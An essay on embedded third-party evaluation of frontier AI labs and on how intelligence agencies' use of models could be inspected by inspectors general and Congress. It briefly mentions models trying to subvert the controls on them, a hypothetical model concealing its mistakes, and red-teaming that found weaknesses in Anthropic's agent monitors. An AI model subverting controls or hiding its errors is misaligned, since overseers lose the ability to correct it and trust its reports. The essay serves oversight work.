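In March, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

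The arrangements then grew. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations:

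- Apollo Research will check whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
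- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics think OpenAI's program falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

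The companies also have a lot of control over what the evaluators publish. They sought this control because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). For example, under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

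The right to disclose a refusal has already proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it exists and that METR's conclusions depend on it. The public knows less about the NSA's tests and isn't even told which models the agency has examined.

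None of the announced agreements appears to cover models in classified use. OpenAI's first assessments cover training and the company's internal use of its models. The METR team at Anthropic has broader access, but an evaluator with an employee's access can't see what happens on the Pentagon's classified networks, because employees can't either. The few Anthropic engineers reportedly inside the NSA could not tell METR what they see there.

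The evaluators' work still has some value for classified users. If METR finds that a model conceals its mistakes, the copy on a classified network probably does the same. This is less certain for a version with different training, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic could let METR test Claude Gov before handing it over, perhaps with the government's consent. METR would not need to see an agency's secrets, and the test could show which refusals Anthropic had removed.

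### Inspectors who can see classified work

Checking how an intelligence agency uses a model requires inspecting the agency as well as the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear plants and banks already accept on-site inspections, and they propose referring the most serious unresolved concerns about a developer to a government body. An intelligence agency is part of the government, so its inspector has to answer to someone other than the officials who run its operations.

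The NSA already has an inspector general, who can read classified records, interview staff, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's director. With the right technical help, an inspector could make many checks that a developer can't. For example, where an agency uses Claude Gov's risk monitor, whose scores Anthropic can't read, an inspector could check each month whether the law and the contract allowed each of the 200 riskiest prompts. If the inspector found that the model kept inventing names in translations, the agency could report the fault to the developer without revealing whose conversations it had translated.

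Few inspectors know how to test a frontier model. Cleared specialists from METR or a similar group could help, though vetting them would take time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and temporarily barring them from certain jobs afterwards, to protect developers' trade secrets. An intelligence agency would want at least as much protection. An evaluator who hoped to work for the agency or sell it a product would also have a reason to be lenient.

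Inspectors general mostly check whether an agency follows the rules, so one who found a model searching legally bought location records on millions of Americans might have no violation to report. Inspectors general also can't order an agency to stop, and the president can remove them.

Suppose an agency breaks a contract by using a model on Americans' data. The arrangements differ in who would find out and who could do something about it.

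| Who might check | Would they find out? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate civilian tester | Probably not, because it examines models rather than their use | No |
| A go-between like AISI | Only if the agency used the model on the go-between's systems | Yes, on those systems |
| The supplier | Usually only through a leak or a report from the agency | Hardly, on an isolated network |
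| Evaluators at the developer | No | No |
| A cleared inspector | Yes, with access to the right records | No, but the inspector could tell Congress |
| A congressional committee | If the agency or an inspector told it | Yes, if Congress passed a law or cut the funding |

Congress is the only one of these that could also change the rules. The intelligence committees can hold closed hearings and help set the agencies' budgets. But members have many other things to oversee and often need help with technical details. Senator Warner, for example, gave an alarming account of the Mythos test that an official later corrected.

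A legislature may also have trouble getting the facts. In November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He argued that good reasons for withholding information from the public don't justify withholding it from a committee that will read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

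Byrne's argument is even stronger for the American intelligence committees, which routinely handle classified material. They could ask the NSA for a list of every serious flaw it had found in a frontier model or with the help of one. For each flaw, the list would give the date the NSA found it, the date it told whoever could repair it, and whether it had used the flaw in between. The list would have to stay secret, but the committees could tell the public whether the usual delay in reporting a flaw was days or months.
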